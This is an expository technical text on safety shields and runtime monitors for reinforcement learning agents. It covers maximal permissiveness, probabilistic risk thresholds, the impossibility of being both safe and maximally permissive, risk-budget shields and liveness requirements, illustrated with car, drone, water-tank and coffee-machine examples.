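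This rule has two disadvantages. Unlike the winning region, it requires the probabilities, or at least good estimates of them. It also stops being useful once an accident is certain. On a dry road at speed 3, three cells from the edge, every action has a risk of 1, so the rule ranks them all equally. If there were a wall instead of a cliff, braking would reduce the impact speed from 3 to 1, but a rule based only on the probability of a crash would not account for this. Braking as a predefined fallback is better here.

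### Halting and editing

Halting is one possible fallback, but it may not always work. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), a computer security paper, analyses monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. One of the policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file, and it terminates the program if it then tries to send a message.

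Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has to decide from what has happened so far. It cannot let an unacceptable run continue because the program might correct it later, since the program might stop first. If it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Every forbidden run therefore has a bad prefix, which is the definition of a safety property. For example, once a customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller does except serving that customer, but it cannot ensure that the customer is served, because the seller may do nothing.

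In the safety game, termination is an extra action, available in every state, after which nothing bad can happen. Every state that isn't already bad is then in the winning region, so the monitor never deadlocks and only has to check the next step. It could even enforce the rule that Pinisetty and colleagues' enforcers could not, by terminating the program after the first event.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied the edit automaton, a more powerful monitor that can insert actions and suppress those the program attempts. It can withhold actions while the program runs as if they had taken effect, then release them once the whole sequence is acceptable. For example, a rule might require a program that does anything to eventually record an audit. This is a liveness property if we leave aside programs that do nothing, and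 a monitor that can only halt programs cannot enforce it. An edit automaton can enforce it by withholding all the program's actions until the audit arrives, then releasing them along with the audit. If the audit never arrives, none of the actions take effect.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every "renewal property" that a computer can check on finite runs and that allows a program to do nothing. In a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties, so edit automata can enforce more than classical shields, but only if the monitor can hold actions back without consequences. Ligatti and colleagues note that this is impossible for actions that involve an outside system or depend on time. For instance, a monitor cannot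 pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply.

### Why a car or a drone needs a plan

Halting has a similar limitation. Schneider points out that a monitor cannot enforce the rule "no user waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource", although it is a safety property. The monitor can terminate the program, but time keeps passing while the user waits. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, termination works, because a terminated program takes no more steps.

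Schneider nevertheless saw "no impediments" to using these monitors in safety-critical systems. That is reasonable for a machine that is harmless when its software stops, but other machines remain dangerous. If the monitor terminates the controller of a car moving at speed 3, three cells from the cliff, the car still rolls over the edge. A drone whose controller stops may fall or drift into a building. The water tank may overflow if the valve stays open and run dry if it stays closed.

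Editing doesn't solve the problem either. If a monitor holds back a drone's command to turn left while it waits for the agent's next action, the drone keeps flying straight. By the time the monitor releases the command, the turn may take the drone into a wall. A shield therefore has to let each action through or replace it within the same time step. This doesn't have to take long. When Pinisetty and colleagues added an enforcer to a pacemaker program connected to a simulated faulty heart, the mean execution time rose from 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds.

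An emergency stop that applies the brakes is more useful than one that only switches off the controller, but braking takes distance. On a dry road, the car at speed 3 can stop in time only if the cliff is more than three cells away. The car must therefore start braking while it is still in the winning region, and the designer must work out in advance where that region ends.

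## What maximal permissiveness means and why it can be achieved

The safety proof requires only that, inside the winning region $W$, a shield allow at least one action in every state and that every allowed action lead only to states in $W$. A shield that allows exactly one safe action per state meets both conditions. For the water tank, such a shield could open the valve at 10 litres or below, close it at 20 or above, and otherwise leave it as it is. The tank would never overflow or run dry, but the agent would have no influence on the water level. Alshiekh and colleagues wanted the agent to find out which levels take little energy to heat, but under this shield the level would normally stay between 10 and 21 litres whatever the agent had learned.

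The classical shield for the same tank gives the agent much more choice. Once the valve has kept its position for three seconds, there are 198 combinations of valve position and water level between 1 and 99 litres. Under the limits worked out earlier, both opening and closing are safe in 186 of them. An agent that looks only at the current state can combine these choices in $2^{186}$ (about $10^{56}$) ways, all of them safe.

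This freedom is useful even without a learning agent. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz point out in *Permissive strategies* that when a temporary fault rules out one move, a controller with several permitted moves can make another instead of waiting. A permissive controller is also easier to refine later, since a very restrictive one may already exclude the refinement engineers need.

### The policies a shield allows

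As before, a shield is a function $T$ that turns a policy $\pi$ into a shielded policy $T(\pi)$. Heck and colleagues say that the shield allows $\pi$ if $T(\pi) = \pi$. Read literally, this equation covers every finite path through the model, including paths that $\pi$ never follows. Consider a policy for the car that always brakes long before the cliff but would accelerate if it ever found itself six cells away at speed 3. The policy never gets into that situation, so it is safe, yet the shield would change its unused plan. The comparison should therefore cover only histories that can occur:

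$$\mathrm{Allow}(T) = \{\, \pi : T(\pi)(\cdot \mid h) = \pi(\cdot \mid h) \text{ for every history } h \text{ with } \Pr\nolimits_\pi(h) > 0 \,\}$$

Here $\Pr_\pi(h)$ is the probability that a run under $\pi$ begins with $h$. Let $\mathrm{Safe}$ be the set of policies that reach a bad state from the initial state $s_0$ with probability 0. A shield is maximally permissive if

$$\mathrm{Safe} \subseteq \mathrm{Allow}(T).$$

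The definition covers all safe policies, including randomized ones and ones that depend on the entire past. The tank shield that allows only one action per state is far from maximally permissive. For example, it changes a safe policy that keeps the tank between 40 and 60 litres.

### The proof

Suppose that $s_0$ lies in $W$ and that the classical shield changes $\pi$ after some history that can occur. We show that $\pi$ is not safe.

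The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to 0 and scales up the rest, so it changes $\pi$ only after histories where $\pi$ gives some probability to an unsafe action. Let $h$ be a shortest such history, let $s$ be its last state, and let $a$ be an unsafe action with $\pi(a \mid h) > 0$. All the actions in $h$ are safe, so $s$ is in $W$.

Because $a$ is unsafe, it can lead to some state $t$ outside $W$. Let $i$ be the rank of $t$ and $p$ the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP. As shown earlier, every policy reaches a bad state from $t$ within $i$ steps with probability at least $p^i$. Hence

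$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{ever bad}) \;\geq\; \Pr\nolimits_\pi(h) \cdot \pi(a \mid h) \cdot P(t \mid s,a) \cdot p^i \;>\; 0.$$

All four factors are positive, so $\pi$ is not safe. The shield therefore leaves every safe policy unchanged.

In the classical setting, even a small risk is enough for the shield to intervene. For example, suppose a policy for the water tank has a 1% chance of ever reaching 3 litres with the valve open, and then closes the valve with probability 1%. The outflow each second is either 0 or 1 litre with equal probability. The tank runs dry if a litre flows out in each of the next three seconds, which happens one time in eight. The policy's total risk is then at least $0.01 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{8}$, or one in 80,000.

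The reverse inclusion follows from the safety guarantee. If the shield leaves $\pi$ unchanged, then $\pi$ behaves exactly like $T(\pi)$, and $T(\pi)$ is safe. The allowed policies are therefore exactly the safe ones:

$$\mathrm{Allow}(T) = \mathrm{Safe}.$$

If the model is right, the first intervention in a run proves that the agent's policy is unsafe. A long record without interventions doesn't prove that it is safe, because the history that triggers an unsafe choice may be too rare to have occurred yet.

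A shield with no memory beyond the model's current state can allow every safe policy, even those that depend on the whole past, because the current state alone determines which actions are safe. Bernet and colleagues prove a version of this for games without probabilities. They rank strategies by the sets of plays they permit, and show that every safety game has a largest winning strategy, which is to stay in $W$. No winning strategy can permit more, because the opponent can force a bad state from any position outside $W$. Anand and colleagues build on this result for their list of forbidden moves.

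### Mixing safe policies

The proof shows that the classical shield works, but not why the requirements that safe policies impose on it never conflict. They could conceivably conflict because a shield responds to one history at a time and has no information about what the policy would have done if events had gone differently.

Suppose policies A and B each control a half-full tank whose valve is closed and free to move. Both keep the valve closed for one more second. Then A opens it and B keeps it closed, regardless of how much water has flowed out. A third policy, C, opens the valve if no water flowed out in that second and keeps it closed if a litre did. C makes the same choices as A in the first case and as B in the second. A shield that allows both A and B must therefore allow C at this point too, because in each case it receives the same input from C as it would from A or B.

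Heck and colleagues call this history mixing. Their histories record the states, the actions, and the policy's action probabilities at each step. A policy belongs to $\mathrm{mix}(P)$, the mixture of a set of policies $P$, if every history that fits it also fits some policy in $P$. They prove that a shield that allows every policy in $P$ also allows every policy in $\mathrm{mix}(P)$.

This limits what any shield can do. If some mixture of safe policies were unsafe, a shield would have to either allow the unsafe mixture or change one of the safe policies, and it would break one of its two promises. With no tolerated risk, this cannot happen. Suppose that a mixture $\pi$ of safe policies reaches a bad state with positive probability. Then there is a finite history $h$ that ends in a bad state and has $\Pr_\pi(h) > 0$. Some safe policy $\pi'$ makes the same choices as $\pi$ at every step of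 $h$. The environment's probabilities are also the same for both, so

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi'}(h) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(h) > 0.$$

But then $\pi'$ reaches a bad state with positive probability, which contradicts the assumption that it is safe.

The argument works because a single finite history is enough to show that a policy is unsafe. This is no longer true when designers tolerate some risk, because they then have to add up the risks of many histories. It also isn't true when they require a liveness property, which no finite history can violate.

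Heck and colleagues also use sets that are closed under mixing to define shields. Given such a set $P$, the shield leaves a choice unchanged if some policy in $P$ fits the history so far and would make the same choice next. Otherwise, it restricts the choice to safe actions. They prove that this shield allows exactly the policies in $P$, provided that $P$ always leaves the agent free to choose among the safe actions. If $P$ is the set of all safe policies, the result is the classical shield, which can allow every choice that any safe policy needs because no combination of these choices is unsafe.

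The definition of mixing excludes switching between policies in the middle of a run, unless some policy in $P$ would have made all the same choices from the start. For example, a policy that keeps the tank between 40 and 60 litres may have no sensible rule for 95 litres, because it never lets the tank get that full. If it took over from a policy that had filled the tank to 95, it might open a closed valve and cause an overflow.

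### When the shield knows only an abstraction

So far, the model and the environment have had the same possible transitions. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues is based on an abstraction, which may also include behaviour that never occurs in the real environment. The shield may then change a policy that is safe in reality.

Suppose the tank's outlet has a mechanism, unknown to the designers, that never lets water out for more than two seconds in a row. Closing the valve at 3 litres is then harmless, because at most 2 litres can flow out in the next three seconds. But the abstraction permits an outflow of 3 litres, so the shield forbids closing the valve. The theorem above doesn't apply to this tank, and its conclusion is false here.

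Alshiekh and colleagues therefore prove a different claim, using the invented environment mentioned earlier. This environment is a second MDP, $\mathcal{M}'$, in which each state pairs a state of the abstraction with an observation, such as a water level. $\mathcal{M}'$ leaves out steps that have no permitted continuation and gives equal probability to every other next step that the abstraction permits. Every finite sequence of observations that the abstraction permits for a given sequence of actions therefore has a positive probability in $\mathcal{M}'$.

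Now suppose that the shield blocks an action after some history. If the action were taken, an opponent could force a violation in finitely many permitted steps. By the earlier argument, the violation would then have positive probability in $\mathcal{M}'$ whatever the learner did afterwards, so a shield that allowed the action would not be safe in $\mathcal{M}'$. $\mathcal{M}'$ cannot be ruled out, because it could have produced everything observed so far.

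In the tank's version of $\mathcal{M}'$, the level behind a closed valve falls by 0 or 1 litre each second with equal probability, so closing the valve at 3 litres empties the tank one time in eight. Even if the designers watched the real tank for a year and never saw three seconds of outflow in a row, $\mathcal{M}'$ could have produced the same record with a tiny probability, so data alone can never strictly rule it out. To lift the block on closing the valve at 3 litres, the designers have to include the outlet's mechanism in the abstraction.

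The proof supports the claim that the shield interferes as little as possible among shields that guarantee safety in every MDP that fits the abstraction. This claim is weaker than maximal permissiveness in the real environment, and how much weaker depends on how coarse the abstraction is. If the abstraction permits only what the environment can do, the two claims coincide. The abstraction permits only what $\mathcal{M}'$ can do, so the proof amounts to applying the earlier theorem to $\mathcal{M}'$.

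### Maximally permissive supervisors

Ramadge and Wonham's 1987 paper on supervisors contains a similar result. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a coffee machine that can grind, brew and pour. The supervisor can disable these three events, but it cannot stop customers from pressing the button. The two legal recipes are one round of grinding followed by two of brewing and, for a stronger coffee, two rounds of grinding followed by three of brewing.

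After the button press, the supervisor permits only grinding. After one round of grinding, it permits both grinding and brewing, and the machine's next step determines which recipe it will follow. After two rounds, the supervisor permits only brewing. It permits pouring after a recipe is complete.

A supervisor that disabled everything it could would never permit a wrong recipe, but it would also prevent the machine from making any coffee after taking an order. Ehlers and colleagues remark that people rarely want such a supervisor. The machine could still serve every customer if the supervisor permitted only the milder recipe, but this would rule out the stronger one unnecessarily.

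*Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) calls a supervisor maximally permissive if every sequence of events that can occur under any other suitable supervisor can also occur under this one. This definition applies directly to shields when no risk is tolerated. The agent's actions are the events a shield can disable, and the environment's responses are the events it cannot. A policy is safe exactly when the classical shield permits every history the policy can produce, so permitting the most histories is equivalent to allowing the most policies.

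This maximum is unique because the union of two controllable sets is also controllable. Ehlers and colleagues prove uniqueness by merging two supervisors into one that permits whatever either of them permits. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the sets of sequences that two suitable supervisors permit. Every sequence in their union is legal because it comes from $K_1$ or $K_2$. If an uncontrollable event follows a sequence in either set, the longer sequence is also in that set, and therefore in the union. Merging the supervisors therefore never permits an illegal sequence, just as mixing safe policies never produces an unsafe policy.

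Merging supervisors also preserves their extra aim, that the system can always go on to complete its task, because any way of completing the task under one of the original supervisors is still available. The supervisor only has to keep completion possible, not bring it about. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (Majumdar and Schmuck, 2020) notes that a unique maximal supervisor does not always exist for processes that run forever and must keep making progress.

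Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt (2020), in *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes*, recast the search for a supervisor as a game in which the supervisor picks a set of events to enable and the plant, the system under control, picks one of them. A pre-shield plays almost the same game, with the agent and the environment together as the plant. It gives the agent a list of safe actions, the agent picks one, and the environment responds.

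### Permissive does not mean lenient or rewarding

A maximally permissive shield may still block most actions. In the slippery corridor that Heck and colleagues used in their experiments, the classical shield let through only 2% of the greedy agent's choices. The figure was the same for the timid agent, which without a shield still had a 12.5% risk of falling into the pit. In a power-management task, where the agent tries to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out, the shield let through 77% of the greedy agent's choices and 98% of the timid agent's. The shield was maximally permissive in all four cases. The low figures in the corridor come from the slippery floor and the decision to tolerate no risk.

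*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that the best policy under a safety constraint may earn less reward than unconstrained learning would. In the earlier lava example, the risky short route was worth about 0.81 and the safe detour about 0.78. A classical shield allows only the detour, so the agent earns about 0.03 less.

A maximally permissive shield allows all safe policies and only those, so the best return under the shield equals the best return of any safe policy. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for its own shield, which works with safety costs. Finding the best policy inside that shield is enough to find the best safe policy.

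A more restrictive shield could also preserve the best safe policy, but only if its designers knew in advance which policy that was. In the water tank they don't, because nobody knows the heating costs. They also can't safely exclude policies that look useless. Any safe rule that picks one action in each state is optimal if the agent earns a reward of 1 each time it follows the rule and 0 otherwise. A shield that forbids even one action the rule needs would then make the highest return unattainable. Such artificial rewards are unlikely in practice, but they show that a shield must allow every such rule to be sure of preserving the best safe return for every possible reward.

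A maximally permissive shield keeps good policies available, but the agent still has to find them. For example, a car that never moves is safe, so the shield allows it to stay parked. Early in training, an agent might even have lower heating costs under the restrictive tank shield, which holds the water between 10 and 21 litres, than under the classical shield, where it can experiment freely. Permissiveness helps later, if the agent learns to make good use of the extra actions.

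Maximal permissiveness also doesn't determine what the shield should do with an unsafe choice. Heck and colleagues point out that different shields can allow exactly the same policies, so shields that replace unsafe choices in different ways can all guarantee safety and be maximally permissive. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the decision to the learning algorithm, which estimates each action's return and takes the allowed action with the highest estimate.

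## Why the two guarantees conflict once risk is tolerated or progress is required

The main complaint about classical shields is that they tolerate no risk. In the slippery corridor, this left the greedy agent with only 2% of its choices. Designers who can accept a small risk may prefer to set a risk threshold $\nu$ above zero. A policy then counts as safe if its probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most $\nu$.

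Heck and colleagues built several shields for this setting. At $\nu = 0.2$, one they call the online shield let through about 94% of the greedy agent's choices in the corridor, and it provably keeps the risk within the threshold. But a threshold of 0.2 tolerates a fall in one run out of five, and the greedy agent falls in only one run out of eight without any shield. At a threshold of 0.1 the online shield let through 20% of its choices, and at 0.05 only the same 2% as the classical shield. The gain also varied between tasks and agents. These are the shares of choices allowed at $\nu = 0.2$:

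| Task and agent | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 12.5% | 2% | 94% |
| Corridor, random | 73% | 12% | 19% |
| Power management, greedy | 48% | 77% | 87% |
| Power management, timid | 6% | 98% | 98% |
| Smaller drone task, greedy | 24% | 21% | 54% |
| Smaller drone task, random | 96% | 72% | 72% |
| Larger drone task, greedy | 91% | 16% | 73% |

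The online shield still changes some policies that are safe at the chosen threshold. Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive.

### Two branches, one run

The proof needs only five states. From the start state, a run moves to a state called Left or a state called Right, each with probability one half. In both states, the agent can act carefully, which leads to a harmless final state, or recklessly, which always leads to the bad state. The threshold is 0.5.

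| Policy | Risk | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Careful on both sides | 0 | Yes |
| Reckless only on Left | 0.5 | Yes |
| Reckless only on Right | 0.5 | Yes |
| Reckless on both sides | 1 | No |

Suppose a shield is both safe and maximally permissive, and attach it to the policy that is reckless on both sides. If the run goes Left, the shield receives the history "start, Left" and a proposal to act recklessly. The policy that is reckless only on Left would have produced the same input, and that policy is safe, so the shield has to allow the proposal. Likewise, if the run goes Right, the shield has to allow the proposal because the policy that is reckless only on Right is safe too. The shield therefore changes nothing, and the run reaches the bad state with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption that the shield is safe.

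The same five states work for any other threshold $\nu$ if the first step has different probabilities. Let $x$ be the smaller of $\nu/2$ and $(1-\nu)/2$. The run goes Left with probability $x$, Right with probability $x$, straight to the bad state with probability $\nu - x$, and otherwise to the harmless state. Being reckless on one side gives a total risk of exactly $\nu$, and being reckless on both sides gives $\nu + x$, which exceeds the threshold.

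More memory or computing power would not help, because the shield lacks information about what the policy would have done on the other branch. The policy that is reckless on both branches is a history mixture of two safe policies. Such mixtures are always safe at a threshold of zero, but at a positive threshold the risk from each branch can stay within the limit while the total exceeds it.

The two promises conflict in some MDPs but not all. If only Left had a reckless action, no policy could exceed a risk of 0.5, and a shield that never intervened would keep both promises. The theorem also depends on what a shield receives as input. A shield that could read the whole policy in advance could calculate the policy's risk and leave the policy alone if that risk was at most $\nu$. Heck and colleagues rule this out by defining shields to receive only the history and the current choice. A shield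 defined this way works with any agent, including one that is still learning and has not yet settled what it would do in the other branch.

### Judging each action separately

The most common shields for probabilistic safety compare the actions available in the current state. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, assign each action $a$ a value $\mathrm{val}(a)$, the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent can still achieve after taking $a$. For a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, their shield allows $a$ if

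$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{val}(a) \leq \min_b \mathrm{val}(b).$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, for example, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. A higher $\delta$ makes the shield stricter. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative limit because in some states every action is risky, and an absolute limit could block them all. The safest action always passes the relative test, so this shield never deadlocks.

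However, the test does not limit the total risk. In an example from Heck and colleagues, recast here as a drone flight, a drone has to cross three windy squares. Each time it rushes across a square, it has a 10% chance of crashing. On the first two squares, the drone can wait for the wind to drop and then cross without risk, but on the third it has to rush. The total risk is 10% if it waits twice, 19% if it waits once and 27.1% if it never waits. At a threshold of 20%, it may rush across one of the first two squares but not both.

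With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows both. On the first square, rushing has a value of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$ and waiting has a value of 0.1. Half of 0.19 is less than 0.1, so rushing passes the test. The values are the same on the second square, so rushing passes again. A correct shield would need a record of what the drone did on the first square, which a shield that only compares current actions does not keep.

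A single decision can also go wrong. If the safest action has a 10% risk and another has a 20% risk, the shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows both, even if the threshold is 10%. If the safest action has no risk, the right-hand side of the test is 0, so for any positive $\delta$ the shield allows only actions with zero risk, as a classical shield does.

Zero risk was achievable in all of Heck and colleagues' test models, so they also tried an additive shield, which limits how much risk an action may add. In many cases it either behaved like the classical shield or had no effect. The greedy agent's risk in the power-management task stayed at 48% under this shield, even at a threshold of 1%. In the corridor, the additive shield allowed only 12% of the random agent's choices, as few as the classical shield did.

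### Keeping a tally of risk

A shield can do better by recording how much risk the agent has already taken. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ again be the lowest achievable risk from $s$, and let $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ be the lowest achievable risk after the agent makes the choice $d$, which may be random. For a history $h$ through states $s_0, \dots, s_t$ with choices $d_1, \dots, d_t$ and a newly proposed choice $d_{t+1}$, Heck and colleagues define the incurred risk as

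$$\mathrm{irisk}(h, d_{t+1}) = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_{k+1}) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big),$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the first $k$ steps of $h$. Each term is the extra risk that a choice added, weighted by the probability of getting to the point where the agent made it.

The optimistic shield allows a choice if the incurred risk is at most $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$. Beyond that, it restricts the agent to the lowest-risk actions. In effect, it assumes the agent takes as little risk as possible on all other branches. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches and about the agent's later choices. It adds up how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous policy, and allows a risky choice only once this total has reached $V_{\max}(s_0) - \nu$, where $V_{\max}$ is the highest risk any policy can cause.

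Suppose the drone tosses a coin on the first windy square to decide whether to rush. If it then waits on the second square, its total risk is 14.5%. If it always rushes across the second square, the total is 23.05%. The threshold of 20% lies between these values, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss and the pessimistic shield makes the drone wait on the first square. Once the drone has waited there, even the pessimistic shield lets it rush across the second square, because the total risk is then at most 19%.

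Now suppose the drone tosses the coin and then always rushes across the second square. The optimistic shield has a budget of $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, and the coin toss uses 0.045. After the second rush, the tally is 0.0855 in runs where the drone also rushed across the first square and 0.09 in runs where it waited. Neither figure exceeds 0.1, so the shield never intervenes, although the policy has a risk of 23.05%. Across both branches, the drone has added $0.045 + 0.0405 + 0.045 = 0.1305$, but in each run the shield counts only part of that sum.

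The optimistic shield is thus maximally permissive but has only a weak form of safety. For any single run, some safe policy would have made the same choices. The pessimistic shield is safe but has only a weak form of permissiveness. It changes a choice only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far. Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic shield to treating a policy as innocent until proven guilty, and the pessimistic shield to treating it as guilty until proven innocent.

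Both shields need few computing resources to run, since they only need to store a running total. But the pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one in the experiments, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive threshold shield.

### Choosing which safe policies to allow

A safe shield for the five-state model can require care everywhere, but it can also allow recklessness on Left and forbid it on Right, or the reverse. It can also split the risk, for example by allowing recklessness with probability up to 0.3 on Left and up to 0.7 on Right. The worst allowed policy then has a risk of $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.5$.

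Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if no other safe shield allows all the same policies and at least one more. The five-state model has infinitely many saturated shields, one for each way of splitting the risk, and none allows everything that another allows. But at threshold zero, the classical shield is the only saturated one, apart from differences in how shields replace unsafe choices.

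Saturated shields exist for every finite MDP and every threshold that some policy can meet. The proof combines everything allowed by a growing chain of safe shields into one shield. If the combined shield allowed an unsafe policy, that policy's risk would exceed $\nu$ within some finite number of steps. Only finitely many histories matter up to that point, so some shield in the chain would already allow all the choices involved and would be unsafe. Every chain therefore has a safe upper bound. Zorn's lemma, a standard result of set theory, then guarantees that a saturated shield exists but gives no way to compute one.

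In practice, Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield using logs of what an agent tried to do. They start with a shield that allows only the lowest-risk actions. For each logged pair of a history and a choice, they calculate the risk of the worst policy the shield would allow if it also allowed that choice. They add the choice if this risk is at most $\nu$. In the five-state model, a log that begins with "reckless on Left" uses up the whole risk budget, so the shield must then reject "reckless on Right". The order of the log therefore matters, because allowing an early choice of little value can rule out a later one that the agent needs more.

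The online shield builds its log during use. It blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, and decides after the episode whether to allow it in future. Updating within the episode would be faster but unsafe. The shield would add only the branch the agent was on, so the budget would always appear unused to an agent that made the risky choice on both branches. The shield would allow the choice every time, and the agent's risk would be 1.

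This method needs a lot of data because each entry covers one exact history. In the smaller drone task, the timid agent's risk without a shield was 1.4%, against a threshold of 20%, but the online shield still blocked 19% of its choices. Memoryless shields, which allow or forbid a choice in a state regardless of the history, learn faster from the same log. For the random agent in the power-management task, one memoryless shield allowed every choice at a threshold of 20%, while the online shield allowed 83%. But for the random agent in the corridor, the same shield was no better than the classical shield, because using the risk budget safely there depends on the history.

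The shields needed moderate computing resources. In the slowest case, the online shield handled about 700 queries a second, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield, and no shield used more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. When Heck and colleagues built shields from existing logs at a threshold of 20%, most came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data.

### Making the agent commit in advance

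*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different solution, which is to add a risk budget to the state. A state of the enlarged model is a pair $(s,q)$, where $q$ is the highest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent may still cause. At the start, $q = \nu$. In each step, the agent picks an action $a$ and also a new budget $\alpha(s')$ for every possible next state $s'$, subject to two conditions:

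$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \leq q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(s') \geq V_{\min}(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

The agent may not allocate more risk than it has, and it must allocate to each next state at least the risk that no policy can avoid there. If the agent chooses at random among several actions, the first condition has to hold on average.

Every policy in the enlarged model is safe because, by induction on $n$, the probability of reaching a bad state from $(s,q)$ within $n$ steps is at most $q$. For $n = 0$ this holds because a bad state has $V_{\min} = 1$, so its budget must be 1. If it holds for $n$ steps, the probability for $n+1$ steps is at most $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s')$, which is at most $q$. At threshold zero, all budgets must be 0, so the agent can move only to states where $V_{\min} = 0$, and the shield reduces to the classical one.

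In the five-state model, the agent must divide its budget at the start, giving Left and Right at most 1 in total. It can be reckless on Left with budgets of 1 and 0, or on Right with budgets of 0 and 1, but not on both. The shield therefore allows all three safe policies in the table above and blocks the unsafe one. The same holds in general, because a safe policy can set each budget to its own remaining risk, so the search for the best safe policy can stay inside this shield.

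This changes the setting, so it is not a way around the impossibility theorem. The proof by Heck and colleagues relies on the shield having no information about the branch the run does not take. In the enlarged model, the agent provides that information by fixing the budgets for both branches before it learns which one it will enter.

An existing agent that outputs only actions cannot do this. A designer could add a rule that divides the budget automatically, but the agent and the rule together would supply only a history and a choice, as in the original setting, so the theorem would still apply. For example, if the rule gave Left and Right equal budgets of 0.5, the policy that is reckless only on Left could be reckless there only half the time, so the shield would change a safe policy. The designers therefore get safety and free choice among all safe policies, but can no longer attach the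 shield to any agent without modifying the agent.

The method may also slow learning, because the budget is a real number and the enlarged model therefore has more states and actions. It requires the transition probabilities, which a classical shield does not need. In practice, designers use an upper estimate of $V_{\min}$, since a budget based on too low an estimate could be impossible to keep. As the estimate approaches the true values, the best return in the enlarged model approaches that of the best safe policy, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold.

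In the experiments, the shielded agents met thresholds between 0.1% and 5% throughout training. The largest task, a version of Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 states even after the designers left out the coins. In a task where the direct route to the goal leads past lava, the agent took noticeably longer to learn with the shield than without it, because it had to find a safer way across.

### Waiting, but not forever

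Maximal permissiveness can also fail when no risk is allowed, if the shield has to enforce progress. For example, suppose a game has two states, Hovering and Landed. At each step, a hovering drone can either keep hovering or land, and once it has landed it stays there. The drone must eventually land. There is no wind and no opponent.

A policy that hovers for ten steps and then lands meets the requirement, and so does one that hovers for a million steps first. A maximally permissive shield must leave all such policies unchanged. However long the drone has hovered, some such policy would hover for one more step and land later, so the shield must allow another step. It must therefore allow hovering at every step, which means it never corrects a drone that never lands.

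Bernet and colleagues use this reasoning to prove a result about games without probabilities. If a game has a largest winning strategy, one that permits everything any other winning strategy permits, then staying in the winning region is enough to win, so the game is essentially a safety game. If staying there were not enough, some infinite run would stay in the winning region and still lose, like the drone that hovers forever. Some winning strategy permits each finite beginning of that run. The largest winning strategy would therefore permit all these beginnings, and with them the whole losing run, so it would not be a winning strategy.

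The hovering game is worse than the case with a risk threshold, because it does not even have a saturated shield. Any shield that guarantees landing must at some point change the choice of a drone that always hovers. Another shield could let this drone hover for one more step and then make it land. The new shield would still guarantee landing and would allow everything the old one did and more, and it could be extended in the same way, without end. The existence proof for saturated shields does not apply here, because no finite part of a run shows that the drone will never land.

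It is not enough to require some chance of landing in every step. If a drone lands with probability 1/4 in the first step, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the probability that it hovers forever is

$$\prod_{k=2}^{\infty}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{k^2}\Big) = \frac12.$$

Requiring at least a 1% chance of landing at every step would guarantee that the agent eventually lands with probability 1, but it would change a policy that hovers for exactly ten steps and then lands.

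A deadline restores the classical guarantees, since "land within 100 steps" is a safety property. But it rules out policies that land later, and any choice of deadline is arbitrary. Bernet and colleagues also use a limit. To find a strategy that permits every behavior that some memoryless winning strategy permits, they count visits to undesirable states, treat an excessive count as a bad state, and solve the resulting safety game. For the hovering drone, this guarantees little permissiveness, since the only memoryless way to win is to land immediately.

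Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, score strategies instead of comparing the runs they permit. Every blocked move carries a penalty, and a strategy's score is its average penalty per step in the long run. If the game can be won, some winning strategy has the lowest possible penalty. But penalties that occur only for a limited time don't affect a long-run average. For the hovering drone, a shield with a landing deadline of one step and a shield with a deadline of a million steps both have an average penalty of zero, because neither blocks any moves after the landing.

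### Strategy templates and STARs

Strategy templates describe winning strategies without a deadline. Anand and colleagues combine three kinds of conditions on the agent's moves:

- The agent must never use an unsafe move.
- It may use a "co-live" move only finitely many times.
- A "live group" is a set of moves. If the agent is infinitely often in a state where such a move is available, it must use moves from the group infinitely often.

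For the hovering drone, the live group contains only the landing move. The template requires that if the drone is in the air infinitely often, it must use this move infinitely often. Since the drone stays down after landing once, this means only that it must not hover forever. The template therefore covers every way of winning this game. This does not contradict the result of Bernet and colleagues, because a template is a condition on entire infinite runs and does not determine whether a shield should allow another step of hovering.

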